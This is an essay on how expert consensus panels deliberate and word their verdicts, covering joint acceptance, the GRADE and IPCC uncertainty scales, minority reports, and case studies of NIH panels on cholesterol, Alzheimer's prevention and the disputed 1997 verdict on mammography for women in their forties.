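Discussion is most useful when members know different things. Suppose eleven panellists take a trial at face value, but the twelfth knows that the drug turned patients' urine orange, so everyone could tell who was taking it. Averaging the panellists' private estimates would give her knowledge a twelfth of the weight, whereas if she mentions it in discussion, all twelve can use it.

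If the panel members have all read the same review and have nothing to add to it, a discussion mainly shows who is confident. Collecting their estimates separately is then better, particularly when one member is much more eminent than the rest.

Discussion can make every panellist more accurate but their average less accurate, because hearing the same arguments makes their errors more correlated. Suppose that before a discussion twelve panellists each have a typical error of 20 percentage points (*s* = 20), and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. By the variance formula, their average has a typical error of 10.3 points. The discussion then reduces each member's error but raises the correlation to 0.6. If *s* falls to 12, the typical error of the average falls slightly, to 9.5 points. If *s* falls only to 15, the typical error of the average rises to 11.9 points.

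A panel can get much of both benefits by separating facts from judgements. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* advises groups to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". On the second afternoon, panellists could write down their estimates before anyone speaks. They could then take turns sharing what they know about the evidence, but not what they have concluded, and afterwards write new estimates for the chair to reveal all at once. With twelve people and five questions, the writing might take half an hour.

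### Letting a position stand

After the votes and estimates, the panel still has to publish something in its own name. Members who lost the vote have to decide whether to sign it, and what they would be agreeing to is less obvious than it seems.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert says that a group jointly accepts a claim when its members openly agree to let it stand as the group's position, whether or not they believe it. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* illustrates this with a faculty board hiring a professor of ethics. A member who preferred candidate B can accept that the board has chosen candidate A, and she won't normally attack the choice in public.

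John Beatty and Alfred Moore think joint acceptance allows too much, because a group can accept a claim so weak that it means nothing. The biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table showing growing support for his theory of how cells store energy, but the version that everyone supported had so little content that declared opponents of the theory could endorse it too. Joint acceptance also permits the Abilene paradox, in which nobody wants to make a fuss, so the group adopts a position that every member privately rejects.

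Beatty and Moore propose deliberative acceptance instead. Members still agree to let a claim stand as the group's position, but they do so because the deliberation was good, meaning that the panel tested the claim against a serious alternative and the minority feel the others heard them as equals. The panel can then openly report the disagreement, and outsiders gain a reason for trust because even members who still think the claim is wrong have vouched for how the panel reached it.

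In practice, a minority may never concede. A panellist who believes that a recommendation will kill children should not let it stand merely because her colleagues listened politely. The panel may also split into several minorities, with no majority to yield to. Beatty and Moore consider the objection but are unwilling to lower their standard. That standard also gives the majority a new reason to pressure dissenters, since the panel has no consensus until they give in. Such pressure could produce agreement that the discussion was fair as easily as it used to produce agreement on the claim.

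Two secret ballots would reduce that risk, one on the claim and one on whether the panel had heard and answered each member's strongest objection. A panel that split 9 to 3 on the claim but voted 12 to 0 that it had heard and answered their objections would give outsiders better grounds for trust than sixteen signatures on a vague sentence. If the three dissenters said their objections had gone unanswered, readers should know that before relying on the verdict. The dissenters could then publish a minority report. Few NIH panels ever issued dissenting views, though the 1980 panel on cervical cancer screening did.

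## Writing a statement that does not claim too much

After a panel votes, it has to put its judgement into words that people outside the panel can use. Suppose it writes, "We do not recommend vitamin E for preventing dementia." A reader can't tell whether the trials showed that vitamin E does nothing or were too poor to show anything, or whether the panel was sure or badly split. The panel may even have thought that the vitamin probably works but has side effects that outweigh the benefit.

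To avoid this, a panel can write separately about four things:

- what the studies found, in numbers where possible
- how good the studies are
- how sure the panel is of its conclusion
- what it thinks people should do, and why

The 1981 panel on Reye's syndrome could have used this layout for aspirin, giving the Ohio figures first, then their weaknesses, then the number of members who thought aspirin probably caused the disease, and finally its advice to parents. Members who were unsure about the cause could still have given firm advice.

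### GRADE

Many medical panels now use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which keeps the quality of evidence apart from the strength of advice. Guyatt and colleagues (2008) set it out in *GRADE*. A panel works through it roughly as follows:

1. It chooses the outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or strokes, and rates the evidence for each outcome separately.
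2. It starts randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low".
3. It lowers the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem. There are five kinds: flaws in how investigators ran the studies, results that conflict, evidence about different patients or treatments from those in question, estimates too imprecise to be useful, and signs that investigators left some results unpublished.
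4. It may raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.
5. It decides separately whether to recommend the treatment, and how strongly.

| Certainty | What the panel believes about the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate. |
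| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different. |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different. |

A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment. A weak one means that many would want it but a good number would not. The strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on harms, costs and how much patients' preferences vary. If excellent trials showed that a drug adds two months of life and causes constant nausea, a panel could be highly certain of the evidence and still make only a weak recommendation.

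Rating the Ohio aspirin study under GRADE still takes a lot of judgement. The study starts at "low" because it was observational. The estimated risk was more than five times as high with salicylates, which would normally raise the rating by two levels. But parents' faulty memories might explain some of the difference, so a strict rater would leave the rating at "low", while a more generous one might raise it to "moderate". GRADE discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence but makes a few exceptions, including one for possible catastrophic harm. Both raters could therefore strongly advise against aspirin, and a critic could see where they had disagreed.

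### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

Unlike GRADE, the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has a scale for how probable a claim is. It has a separate scale for how far readers should rely on the science behind a claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) explain both in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

The IPCC's authors first judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine these judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they have enough confidence to give a probability, they choose a term from a fixed list:

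| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone who has just borrowed a coin from a magician might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and would change the estimate after a few tosses.

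Readers don't remember the range that the table gives for each term. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed IPCC sentences to members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term.

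Such misreadings can change decisions. Suppose a town council will build a flood wall if the chance of a serious flood is above 75%. The scientists write "very likely", meaning at least 90%, but the councillors read it as about 65% and don't build. Writing "very likely (90–100%)" takes only a few more characters, and it also lets people check the panel's calibration later, which they can't do with words like "may" and "could".

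### Cholesterol in 1984

The panel at the 1984 cholesterol conference had neither system. It wrote that science had established "beyond a reasonable doubt" that lowering blood cholesterol would reduce heart attacks (quoted in the medical magazine Proto, 2021). The panel limited this claim to people whose cholesterol was definitely raised. It used a softer phrase about reasonable assurance for its advice that everyone over two should change their diet. So the panel distinguished degrees of certainty, but without a defined scale readers could easily miss the difference.

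The panel had relied on the trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. As Baratz records, men on the drug had 24% fewer definite deaths from heart disease and 19% fewer non-fatal heart attacks. The investigators' 1984 report also gave the absolute risks. Over seven years, 7% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.6% of those on placebo. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, so about 63 men would have to take the drug for seven years for one of them to avoid a heart attack or death from heart disease.

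The drug barely changed the total number of deaths, partly because more of the men taking it died by accident or violence. The investigators could not think how the drug might have caused this, so they attributed it to chance. They were probably right, but a panel advising a whole nation should have told readers that the trial had not shown that the drug lengthened lives.

A bigger gap between the trial and the advice was that the trial did not compare diets. According to CrossFit's *The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial* (2019), a summary by a fitness company, the investigators told both groups to eat less fat and cholesterol. The trial therefore compared only a drug with a placebo, and it could not show whether changing one's diet prevents heart attacks. Ahrens called the panel's conclusions "unjustifiable extrapolations". A panel using GRADE would have had to consider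 lowering its rating for evidence this indirect.

The panel's defenders reasonably answered that they had never claimed to rely on one trial. In *Consensus conference on cholesterol and heart disease*, Jacoby, Rose and Steinberg (1985) denied that the panel's conclusions had been settled in advance and cited other research linking cholesterol to heart disease. Daniel Steinberg, who had chaired the panel, later wrote in *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part IV* (2006) that evidence from animals, genetics, population studies and earlier trials had still left most clinicians unpersuaded at the start of the 1980s. In his account, the field lacked only a large, long, double-blind trial, and the 1984 trial supplied it.

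The best argument for advising everyone came from men screened for a different trial. *diet cholesterol and coronary heart disease*, a paper on the research programme behind the cholestyramine trial, reports that among more than 350,000 of these men, deaths from heart disease rose steadily with cholesterol above about 170 milligrams per decilitre, an ordinary level. If the relationship was causal, many people with unremarkable cholesterol could benefit from lowering it. But these participants were also all men, and the data could not show what would happen if they ate differently.

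Other panels on the same subject stayed closer to the trial evidence. The Canadian Task Force's *Lowering the Blood Total Cholesterol Level to Prevent Coronary Heart Disease* (1993) found "fair evidence" for a diet lower in saturated fat and cholesterol, but only for men aged 30 to 59 whose cholesterol was above a stated level. It found too little evidence to decide for or against testing everyone. The US Preventive Services Task Force also gave separate verdicts for different groups. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against routine cholesterol screening in people over 65 without symptoms, graded this verdict C, and left the decision to be made case by case. The US task force later changed what C meant, which is a good reason to print the meaning next to the grade.

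By 1990, in contrast, a US federal panel was giving specific advice on reducing cholesterol to all Americans over the age of two, including people at low risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Cholesterol Cut Even if Disease Risk Is Low*.

The 1984 panel's claim about cholesterol drugs has held up better than its dietary advice. Lowering high cholesterol with drugs does prevent heart attacks, and *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part V* (2006) recounts how the arrival of statins removed most of the remaining doubt. *Dietary fats*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, notes that US guidelines dropped total fat and dietary cholesterol as concerns but kept a limit on saturated fat. If the panel had rated each claim separately, readers in 1985 would have known which ones were more likely to change.

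### Alzheimer's disease in 2010

In April 2010 a panel of 15 met to judge whether anything prevents Alzheimer's disease. NIH held the meeting as a State-of-the-Science Conference, the label it used when evidence was weak, although the cover of the statement carries NIH's other conference label. Williams, Plassman and colleagues (2010) reviewed the research for the panel in *Preventing Alzheimer's disease and cognitive decline*.

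The main conclusion of *NIH Consensus Development Conference Statement on Preventing Alzheimer’s Disease and Cognitive Decline* (Daviglus, Bell and colleagues, 2010) was that "firm conclusions cannot be drawn about the association of any modifiable risk factor" with either Alzheimer's or cognitive decline. The panel had GRADE ratings of the evidence, and it answered several questions under two headings, "What We Know" and "Limitations". Studies had linked diabetes, smoking and depression to a higher risk, and exercise, mental activity and a diet rich in vegetables to a lower one, but the panel rated the quality of this evidence as low. People who exercise also differ in other ways, and depression might be an early sign of the disease rather than a cause. Researchers had also used different definitions of Alzheimer's.

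The statement was admirably restrained, but the panel blurred an important distinction. A treatment may lack good evidence that it works because nobody has tested it properly or because it failed a proper test. The herb ginkgo biloba had failed such a test. In *Ginkgo biloba for Prevention of Dementia*, DeKosky and colleagues (2008) had given ginkgo or a placebo to 3,069 elderly people and followed them for about six years. The rate of dementia was 1.12 times as high in the ginkgo group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.33, so even the most favourable end of the range is only a 6% reduction.

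A hypothetical trial of 60 people might find a ratio of 1.0 with an interval from 0.4 to 2.5. Like the ginkgo trial, it would show no statistically significant effect. But its result would be compatible with a drug that more than halves the risk of dementia, whereas the ginkgo trial makes a useful benefit unlikely.

Alzforum's *NIH Calls for More (and Different) Research on Preventive Measures*, a report on an Alzheimer's research website, lists a high level of evidence that ginkgo does not alter the risk of Alzheimer's. But in its statement, the panel described the large trial and concluded that "evidence is insufficient to support the efficacy" of ginkgo. A reader could take that to mean that ginkgo was still worth trying. The panel was clearer about cholinesterase inhibitors, which are drugs for people who already have the disease, and wrote that they do not effectively prevent it.

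The panel's critics also blurred the distinction between lacking strong evidence that something works and having strong evidence that it doesn't. In *NIA statement on Prevention of AD* (2010), the neurologist Michael Rafii accepted the panel's verdict but objected to the gloomy headlines. A panellist had said there was no high level of evidence that supplements, mental exercise or medications could prevent Alzheimer's. Rafii replied that one could also say there was no high level of evidence that they do *not* prevent it. That is fair for mental exercise but wrong for ginkgo, because there was strong evidence that ginkgo does not prevent it.

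### What to do in the meantime

The Alzheimer's Association agreed that the field needed more research but refused to withdraw its advice to stay active and eat well. Some researchers sided with it. John Breitner of McGill University wrote in a comment on Alzforum that "absence of proof is not proof of absence," though he accepted that the panel had applied the current standards of evidence-based medicine. A commenter from the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought those standards were the problem. He argued that nobody will ever randomly assign people to decades of bad food and no exercise, so it makes little sense to demand the same proof for walking as for a new drug.

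*What's Going on With Alzheimer's Coverage in the Media?*, a hostile HuffPost column, compared the panel to officials who had dismissed the early studies of smoking and lung cancer as mere associations. The comparison is weak because smokers' risk of lung cancer was many times that of non-smokers, and few hidden differences between people could explain so large a gap. But the panel described most of the associations with Alzheimer's as small to moderate.

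The Santa Barbara commenter had the better objection, because the panel could have kept its low rating and still given advice. Exercise is cheap, fairly safe and good for the heart. The panel's chair, Martha Daviglus, gave that advice a month later in the Los Angeles Times' *Dealing with dementia* (2010), telling readers to stay physically and mentally active, watch the known risk factors for chronic disease, and not spend money on products with little or no proven benefit. Alzforum's *Last Word From NIH Panel on AD Prevention* describes a paper that panel members and the reviewers wrote together the following year. They kept the "low" ratings but recommended an active, healthy life until better evidence arrived. The panel would have faced less criticism if its original statement had included this recommendation.

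Later research has partly filled the gap. In the Finnish FINGER trial, Ngandu and colleagues (2015) gave about half of 1,260 older people at raised risk a programme of diet, exercise, mental training and health checks. After two years, this group's cognitive test scores had improved 25% more than the control group's. In *Preventing Cognitive Decline and Dementia* (2017), a National Academies committee still called the evidence on exercise, mental training and blood pressure treatment encouraging but inconclusive.

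Two trials published in 2025 added to the evidence. The US POINTER trial, by Baker and colleagues, compared an intensive lifestyle programme with a lighter one among 2,111 people. Scores improved faster in the intensive group, by 0.029 standard deviations a year. The difference was small, and the trial measured test scores rather than dementia. A trial by He and colleagues tested intensive treatment of high blood pressure among almost 34,000 people in villages across rural China. After four years, dementia was 15% less common in the villages given intensive treatment than in those given usual care.

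The 2010 panel found the trials of blood pressure drugs insufficient, but the Santa Barbara commenter wanted it to recommend treating high blood pressure anyway. His advice turned out to be right, though the panel was also right that nobody yet had firm evidence for it. The panel listed blood pressure drugs, exercise and mental activity among the subjects of ongoing studies that might change its conclusions, so readers knew where to look. NIH now warns on its archive page, *Previous Conference Statements*, that old statements are probably out of date in places and "at worst simply wrong". A panel can make that warning more useful by listing the results that would change its mind.

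### Must consensus be bland?

Early critics feared that NIH's panels would produce what one of them, Drummond Rennie, called "bland generalities that represent the lowest common denominator of a debate". The worry was natural because every member had a veto over the text.

In *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983*, RAND researchers Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler (1984) analysed the content of 24 statements to find features that might affect whether doctors noticed them and followed their advice. The statements varied in how discursive, how scholarly and how didactic they were, with "didactic" meaning that they were practical and gave clinicians detailed guidance. The researchers recommended the didactic style and suggested that doctors would be more likely to act on specific instructions for different kinds of patients.

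The variation is some evidence that a panel can agree on a text without making it bland. But the analysis could not show whether a panel had watered down its views, because that would require knowing what its members thought before drafting. A didactic style also does not make a statement accurate. The cholesterol panel gave clear instructions to almost the entire population, but its critics would have preferred a more cautious statement.

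NIH later asked panels to add a short section of conclusions and recommendations. Two attempts to bring a science writer into the drafting failed because the panellists would not tolerate outside editing.

A panel can be specific about what it doesn't know. A vague statement might read, "Physical activity may play a role in maintaining cognitive health in some older adults." Using the same evidence, the 2010 panel could have written, "One small, good trial found that exercise slightly slowed decline in people with memory problems. We do not know whether it prevents Alzheimer's. We recommend it because it is good for the heart." Every panellist could have signed the second version, and readers would have learned something from it.

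### Minority reports

When members can't agree even on an honest account of their uncertainty, dissenters can publish a minority report. NIH offered every panel this option. NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997) included a minority report, but in its foreword the head of the coordinating office counted only two others in the previous 102 conferences. Baratz had written that "several" statements included dissenting views by the end of the 1980s, but she may have counted disagreements that panels mentioned in the main text.

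Only two of the 102 conferences had any dissenters, which is strikingly few for a programme that picked topics because they were controversial. If each panel had 12 members, each of whom independently dissented with probability *q*, a panel would have no dissenters with probability (1 − *q*)¹². For 100 of the 102 panels to have none, *q* would have to be about 0.0016, or one panellist in 600. Real panellists are not independent, but it is hard to believe that only one expert in 600 disagreed with anything important. Many more must have settled for wording they could accept, or kept quiet.

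In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), John Beatty studied a group of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to recommend a limit on the public's exposure to radiation. They disagreed about how much genetic damage radiation would do, and they worried that if they aired the dispute, people would doubt that geneticists had the expertise to advise on the matter at all. In Beatty's account, this worry shaped how much of their disagreement they revealed.

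This is a single case, and a committee may have better reasons to issue a unanimous statement. A public health warning with five dissenting footnotes may confuse the people it is supposed to protect. But the geneticists' incentive exists on any panel whose members care about their profession's standing, and acting on it is self-defeating once outsiders know about it. If panels would publish a unanimous statement 98% of the time whether the evidence was strong or weak, Goldman's ratio is 1, and unanimity should not change anyone's mind.

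A useful minority report is short. The dissenters should quote the sentences they reject, explain which evidence or value judgement led them to a different view, and state what they would have written instead. Readers can then see, for example, that all twelve members agree on the size of a benefit and that the two dissenters differ from the rest only on whether it is worth the harm.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

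Beatty's geneticists assumed that the public would trust them less if they admitted their doubts. Van der Bles and colleagues later tested this assumption in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Some participants read only a figure, such as an unemployment rate. Others read the figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

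People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. If trust fell by that much, 58% of the people who saw only the number would trust it more than the average person who also saw the uncertainty. A panel could reasonably accept that loss of trust, and it can reduce the loss by giving a range instead of a vague caution.

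Telling people that the evidence itself is poor seems to reduce trust more. Schneider and colleagues (2021) found in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* that people trusted a claim about a public health measure less, and thought the measure less effective, when they learned that the claim rested on low-quality evidence. People who were told nothing about quality reacted much as if the evidence had been good. This is a reason to publish the quality rating, since a panel that omits it lets readers assume the evidence is good.

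Sceptical readers may trust a candid statement more than a persuasive one. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included harms and uncertainties. The topics were COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power. People who began with negative or neutral views found the balanced message more trustworthy. But the persuasive message on nuclear power won more support for the technology, even though readers rated the message as less trustworthy. A panel that wants influence may therefore be tempted to overstate its case.

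Reporting open disagreement is riskier than reporting a numerical range. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of conflict among scientists tended to have negative ones. So the geneticists had some reason for their fear. But most of these experiments measure how people react to a short message on the day they read it, not what happens to their trust if they learn years later that a seemingly unanimous panel had been divided.

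## What happens when a verdict is rejected: breast screening in 1997

In January 1997 NIH returned to the subject of its first conference, whether healthy women should have regular mammograms, but this time only for women aged 40 to 49. The panel was neutral, its members came from outside the federal government, 32 experts testified in public, and an audience of 1,100 could comment on the draft. The panel declined to recommend regular screening, but nine weeks later the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that had asked for the conference, recommended it.

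### How the question came back

The 1977 panel had found no convincing case for routine mammography under 50, but official advice later came to favour it. The Cancer Letter, a cancer policy newsletter, traces the changes in its timeline *Five decades of controversy over mammography for younger women*. In the late 1980s the institute, the American Cancer Society and about 18 other organisations recommended a mammogram every one or two years from the age of 40. In 1992 Canadian investigators published a trial designed for women in their forties, in which those who had mammograms did no better than those who didn't. Radiologists replied that the randomisation must have gone wrong, because the first round of screening had found more advanced cancers in the screened group than in the control group.

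Samuel Broder, the institute's director, did not think it should claim that mammograms saved lives unless the evidence was statistically significant. In September 1993 he proposed dropping the guideline for women in their forties. The National Cancer Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, voted 14 to 1 to ask him to wait. He dropped the guideline in December anyway, and at a congressional hearing a few weeks later one representative called the institute racist, sexist and callous.

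By 1996 Swedish researchers were reporting fewer deaths among women who had started screening in their forties, and Broder's successor, Richard Klausner, wanted to revisit the question. To avoid appearing biased, he asked NIH's coordinating office to run the conference, and nobody at his institute chose the panel. But institute staff did much of the planning committee's work, so the conference was not fully independent of the institute.

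### Three days in January

The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997) describes the conference, held from 21 to 23 January. Two Swedish trials now showed statistically significant reductions in breast cancer deaths, of 44% in Gothenburg and 36% in Malmö. Yet Ingvar Andersson, who led the Malmö trial, told the panel he thought the costs of screening outweighed the benefits for women under 50, and that the choice was a matter of personal preference.

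The panel finished its draft at 3:15 a.m. on 23 January. Less than six hours later its chair, the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, read it aloud. The panel had concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties. It said that each woman should decide for herself, and that insurers should pay for the mammograms if she chose to have them.

Before Gordis had finished reading, people were queuing about ten deep at the microphones, and they questioned the panel for an hour and a half. Several asked what had happened to the Swedish results. In the draft, the panel had written only that "some studies" showed fewer deaths after ten years, and that screening women in their forties might not be the reason. Donald Berry, a statistician on the panel, said that its members admired the Swedish trials. Laszlo Tabar, who ran a mammography department in Sweden, answered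 that he saw no trace of admiration in the text, and the audience applauded. Daniel Kopans, head of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital, said that releasing the document uncorrected would be fraudulent. He also asked panellists who received money from the National Cancer Institute to raise their hands. Gordis consulted NIH staff and replied that they saw no conflict of interest.

### From 15% to one woman in a thousand

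The dispute turned on eight randomised trials involving about 180,000 women. Klausner (1997), in *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, put the pooled reduction in breast cancer deaths at about 15%. He also said that a woman had about 1 chance in 190 of dying from a breast cancer that developed in her forties, which is 5.3 in 1,000. Screening would therefore prevent about

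5.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.8 deaths per 1,000 women.

In its final statement, published by NIH, the panel estimated that regular screening would extend the lives of between 0 and 10 women in every 10,000, with a central figure of 4, or one in 2,500. Andersson's estimate from his own trial was higher, at 15 deaths prevented per 10,000 women over ten years, according to CancerNetwork.

False alarms were much more common. The panel estimated that up to 300 of every 1,000 women who had yearly mammograms from the age of 40 would have at least one abnormal result within ten years. Klausner thought that about a quarter of these would lead to a biopsy, and that about a quarter of the biopsies would find cancer. By the panel's figures, doctors would have to screen 2,500 women to extend one life. At the panel's upper estimate, about 750 of those women would have an abnormal result, and by Klausner's fractions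 about 140 would have a biopsy that found no cancer. Klausner warned that such rates varied greatly between countries. Andersson expected only 125 false positives per 1,000 women, less than half the panel's upper estimate.

Berry also told the advisory board in February that he estimated regular screening would save between 2,000 and 5,000 days of life among 1,000 women, according to the minutes of the National Cancer Advisory Board (1997). That is an average of two to five days each, but almost every woman would gain nothing, and the rare woman who avoided a fatal cancer might gain many years.

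Even the 15% was uncertain. Results in the eight trials ranged from a 44% reduction in deaths to a 14% increase. Berry explained that the usual way of pooling trials assumes they all measure the same effect, so it overstates the precision of the result if the effect differs between populations and screening schedules. He used a model that allowed for some differences and got a 17% reduction, with an 80% probability that there was any benefit.

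It was also unclear which mammograms had helped. Many women had joined the trials in their late forties and continued screening after 50, an age at which everyone agreed it worked. Berry attributed 30 to 40% of the reduction to mammograms after the age of 49. If he was right, the benefit of screening in the forties would fall from about 4 women per 10,000 to about 2.6. Kopans disagreed, saying that in the three trials with suitable data, most of the benefit came from cancers found before 50. But the trials may also have understated what screening does for a woman who attends, because some women assigned to mammograms never went and some in the control groups had them elsewhere.

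### Nine weeks of reaction

At the press conference on 23 January, a reporter asked Klausner for his opinion, and Gordis invited him to speak. He said that the data did support screening women in their forties and that the panel's report did not give women all the evidence they needed. The American Cancer Society said it was disappointed and repeated its advice to have a mammogram every one to two years. The next morning, the New York Times reported on its front page that the panel's conclusions had "shocked" Klausner. He later said that the audience's anger had shocked him, and that he agreed with the conclusion but disliked the tone. By then the public had heard that the director rejected his own agency's panel. KFF (1997), a health policy organisation, found that 65% of women had closely followed the news about NIH's advice.

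On 4 February the Senate voted 98 to 0, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00005*, for a resolution urging the advisory board to consider restoring the guideline that Broder had dropped, or to direct the public to other organisations' guidelines. The text in the Congressional Record (1997) cites the two most favourable Swedish trials but omits the Canadian one.

The following day Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the institute's budget, held the first of four hearings. Susan Chu, an epidemiologist on the panel, defended its decision to Congress. "We should not create certainty where there is none," she said, according to EpiMonitor's *Review of Epidemiologic Data on Breast Cancer Screening Evokes Strong Reactions*.

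Meanwhile, members were withdrawing their support for the verdict, which had been unanimous when the conference closed. Oncology NEWS International's *NCAB to Consider Mammography in Forties* reported that Jeanne Petrek, a breast surgeon, had resigned. Daniel Sullivan, a radiologist, was refusing to sign unless the final text gave a better account of benefits and risks. At that point neither wanted to recommend screening to every woman in her forties, but by the time NIH posted the final statement on 20 March, Sullivan and Ruthann Zern, an obstetrician and gynaecologist, had written a minority report recommending it. Only ten of the original 13 members still supported the verdict.

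The advisory board met on 25 February and could not agree on a recommendation. Its chair, Barbara Rimer, said that research could not show exactly when women should start having mammograms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Advise on Mammograms*. The board set up a subcommittee and expected to take about two months.

The Cancer Letter's *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (1997) reports that Specter complained the delay could lead to deaths. Unnamed sources said he had threatened to call for Klausner's resignation, which he denied. Rimer wrote to Specter that she would resign if Klausner had to. On 23 March the American Cancer Society changed its advice to a mammogram every year, and officials at the White House and the health department pressed the institute to give the same advice.

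On 27 March the board recommended a mammogram every one to two years for women in their forties at average risk. The vote was 17 to 1 by mail ballot, according to the later pages of The Cancer Letter's *As Zeneca Buys Salick, Implications For Oncology Managed Care Uncertain* (1997). Klausner accepted the recommendation, and President Clinton praised it for giving women "clear, consistent guidance".

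Members of the board denied that politics had decided the matter, and some evidence supports them. They refused to recommend yearly screening, and Klausner had kept the White House's demands from most of them. In 1993 the board had also favoured keeping the guideline. But EpiMonitor objected that the board had reviewed no new data, and one member, Ellen Stovall, said that public pressure had rushed the decision. Outsiders could not tell from the vote whether the members had become more convinced by the evidence or more anxious to end the argument.

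### What they disagreed about

Rimer pointed out that the consensus panel's, the cancer society's and her board's estimates of the reduction in deaths differed by no more than two percentage points. Their figures appear below with the minority report's and Klausner's. The society's figure comes from its workshop report, as quoted in The Cancer Letter's *In Turnaround, NCAB To Advise Screening Mammography For Women In Their Forties* (1997).

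| Who | Estimated reduction in breast cancer deaths | Advice for women in their forties |
|---|---|---|
| Panel majority | 16% | Each woman should decide |
| Minority report | 17% | Regular screening for all |
| Klausner, in February | 15% | Each woman should decide |
| American Cancer Society | 18% | A mammogram every year |
| Advisory board | 17% | A mammogram every one to two years |

The factual dispute was therefore mostly about how far to trust an agreed estimate. The minority called the reduction statistically significant and said the majority did not accept this. Yet the majority's own 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 28%, which excludes zero and so normally counts as significant. The majority reasonably doubted whether screening before 50 had caused the reduction, but it made this doubt less clear by calling the result a "trend".

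The larger disagreement was about values. The majority distinguished between choosing for oneself or one's family, advising a patient, and making a recommendation to a whole population. It argued that the last needs the strongest evidence because it applies to millions of healthy people. A doctor might therefore sensibly recommend a mammogram to a patient even though the evidence did not justify telling every woman to have one. Sullivan and Zern rejected this distinction. They wrote that if they thought a mammogram was right for a relative aged 45, they would recommend it to 45-year-old women in general.

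Their position is consistent, but it assumes that other women weigh the benefits and harms as they do. Ellen Sigal, an advisory board member whose life had been deeply affected by breast cancer, said she would rather have many more false positives than miss a cancer. Frances Visco, who led the National Breast Cancer Coalition, supported the panel even though a mammogram had found her own cancer when she was 39 (Congressional Record, 1997). No trial could show which of them was right. Both sides on the panel wanted women to have the facts, the freedom to refuse screening and insurance that covered it, so in practice they disagreed about what a doctor should suggest to a woman with no strong preference.

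The majority's distinction also helps to explain why the Danish panel of 1983 was less favourable to screening women over 50 than NIH's 1977 panel. The 1977 panel judged projects that were already screening volunteers, while the Danish panel considered screening a whole population. Two panels could agree on what the same trials showed and still answer those questions differently.

The complaints about tone were partly justified. The panel devoted a section to harms such as anxiety, false reassurance and radiation. It included an estimate, based on people exposed to much higher doses, that yearly mammograms might cause one extra breast cancer death per 10,000 women. Berry later told the advisory board that deaths from radiation and from missed cancers should not be counted as separate risks, because the trials' comparison of breast cancer deaths would already include them.

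### What the panel could have done differently

The most useful change to the draft would have been to discuss the Swedish trials by name. Rimer complained that it gave no relative risks or confidence intervals and did not explain why the panel disagreed with the new data. One more paragraph could have given the Gothenburg and Malmö results, the contrary Canadian result, and the panel's reason for preferring to pool all eight trials. Kopans would still have objected, but Klausner and Rimer might not have.

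The final statement included the pooled estimate and its interval, and a more cautious passage on radiation. By then eight weeks had passed, and NIH put the text on its website without announcing it. The panel could have avoided this by releasing only its main findings in January and publishing the statement after a few weeks of checking. Rimer thought it might be impossible for anyone to digest so much new data and write a report overnight. A delay would also have given Petrek, Sullivan and Zern time to raise their objections before the panel told reporters that it agreed.

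Amy Langer, who led an alliance of breast cancer organisations and had helped plan the conference, asked the panel to show the figures for women in their fifties alongside those for women in their forties. The comparison would have helped both sides. Kopans said that only three or four women per 1,000 benefited from screening in their fifties, which made the benefit for women in their forties look less trivial. Readers could also have seen that the benefit for the younger women was several times smaller.

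When Tabar asked from the floor whether the panel had a statistician besides Berry, Gordis said no. But another panellist, David Hoel, chaired a university department of biometry and epidemiology. If Hoel had checked Berry's analysis and said so, the audience would have had less reason to think that the verdict depended on one man's calculations.

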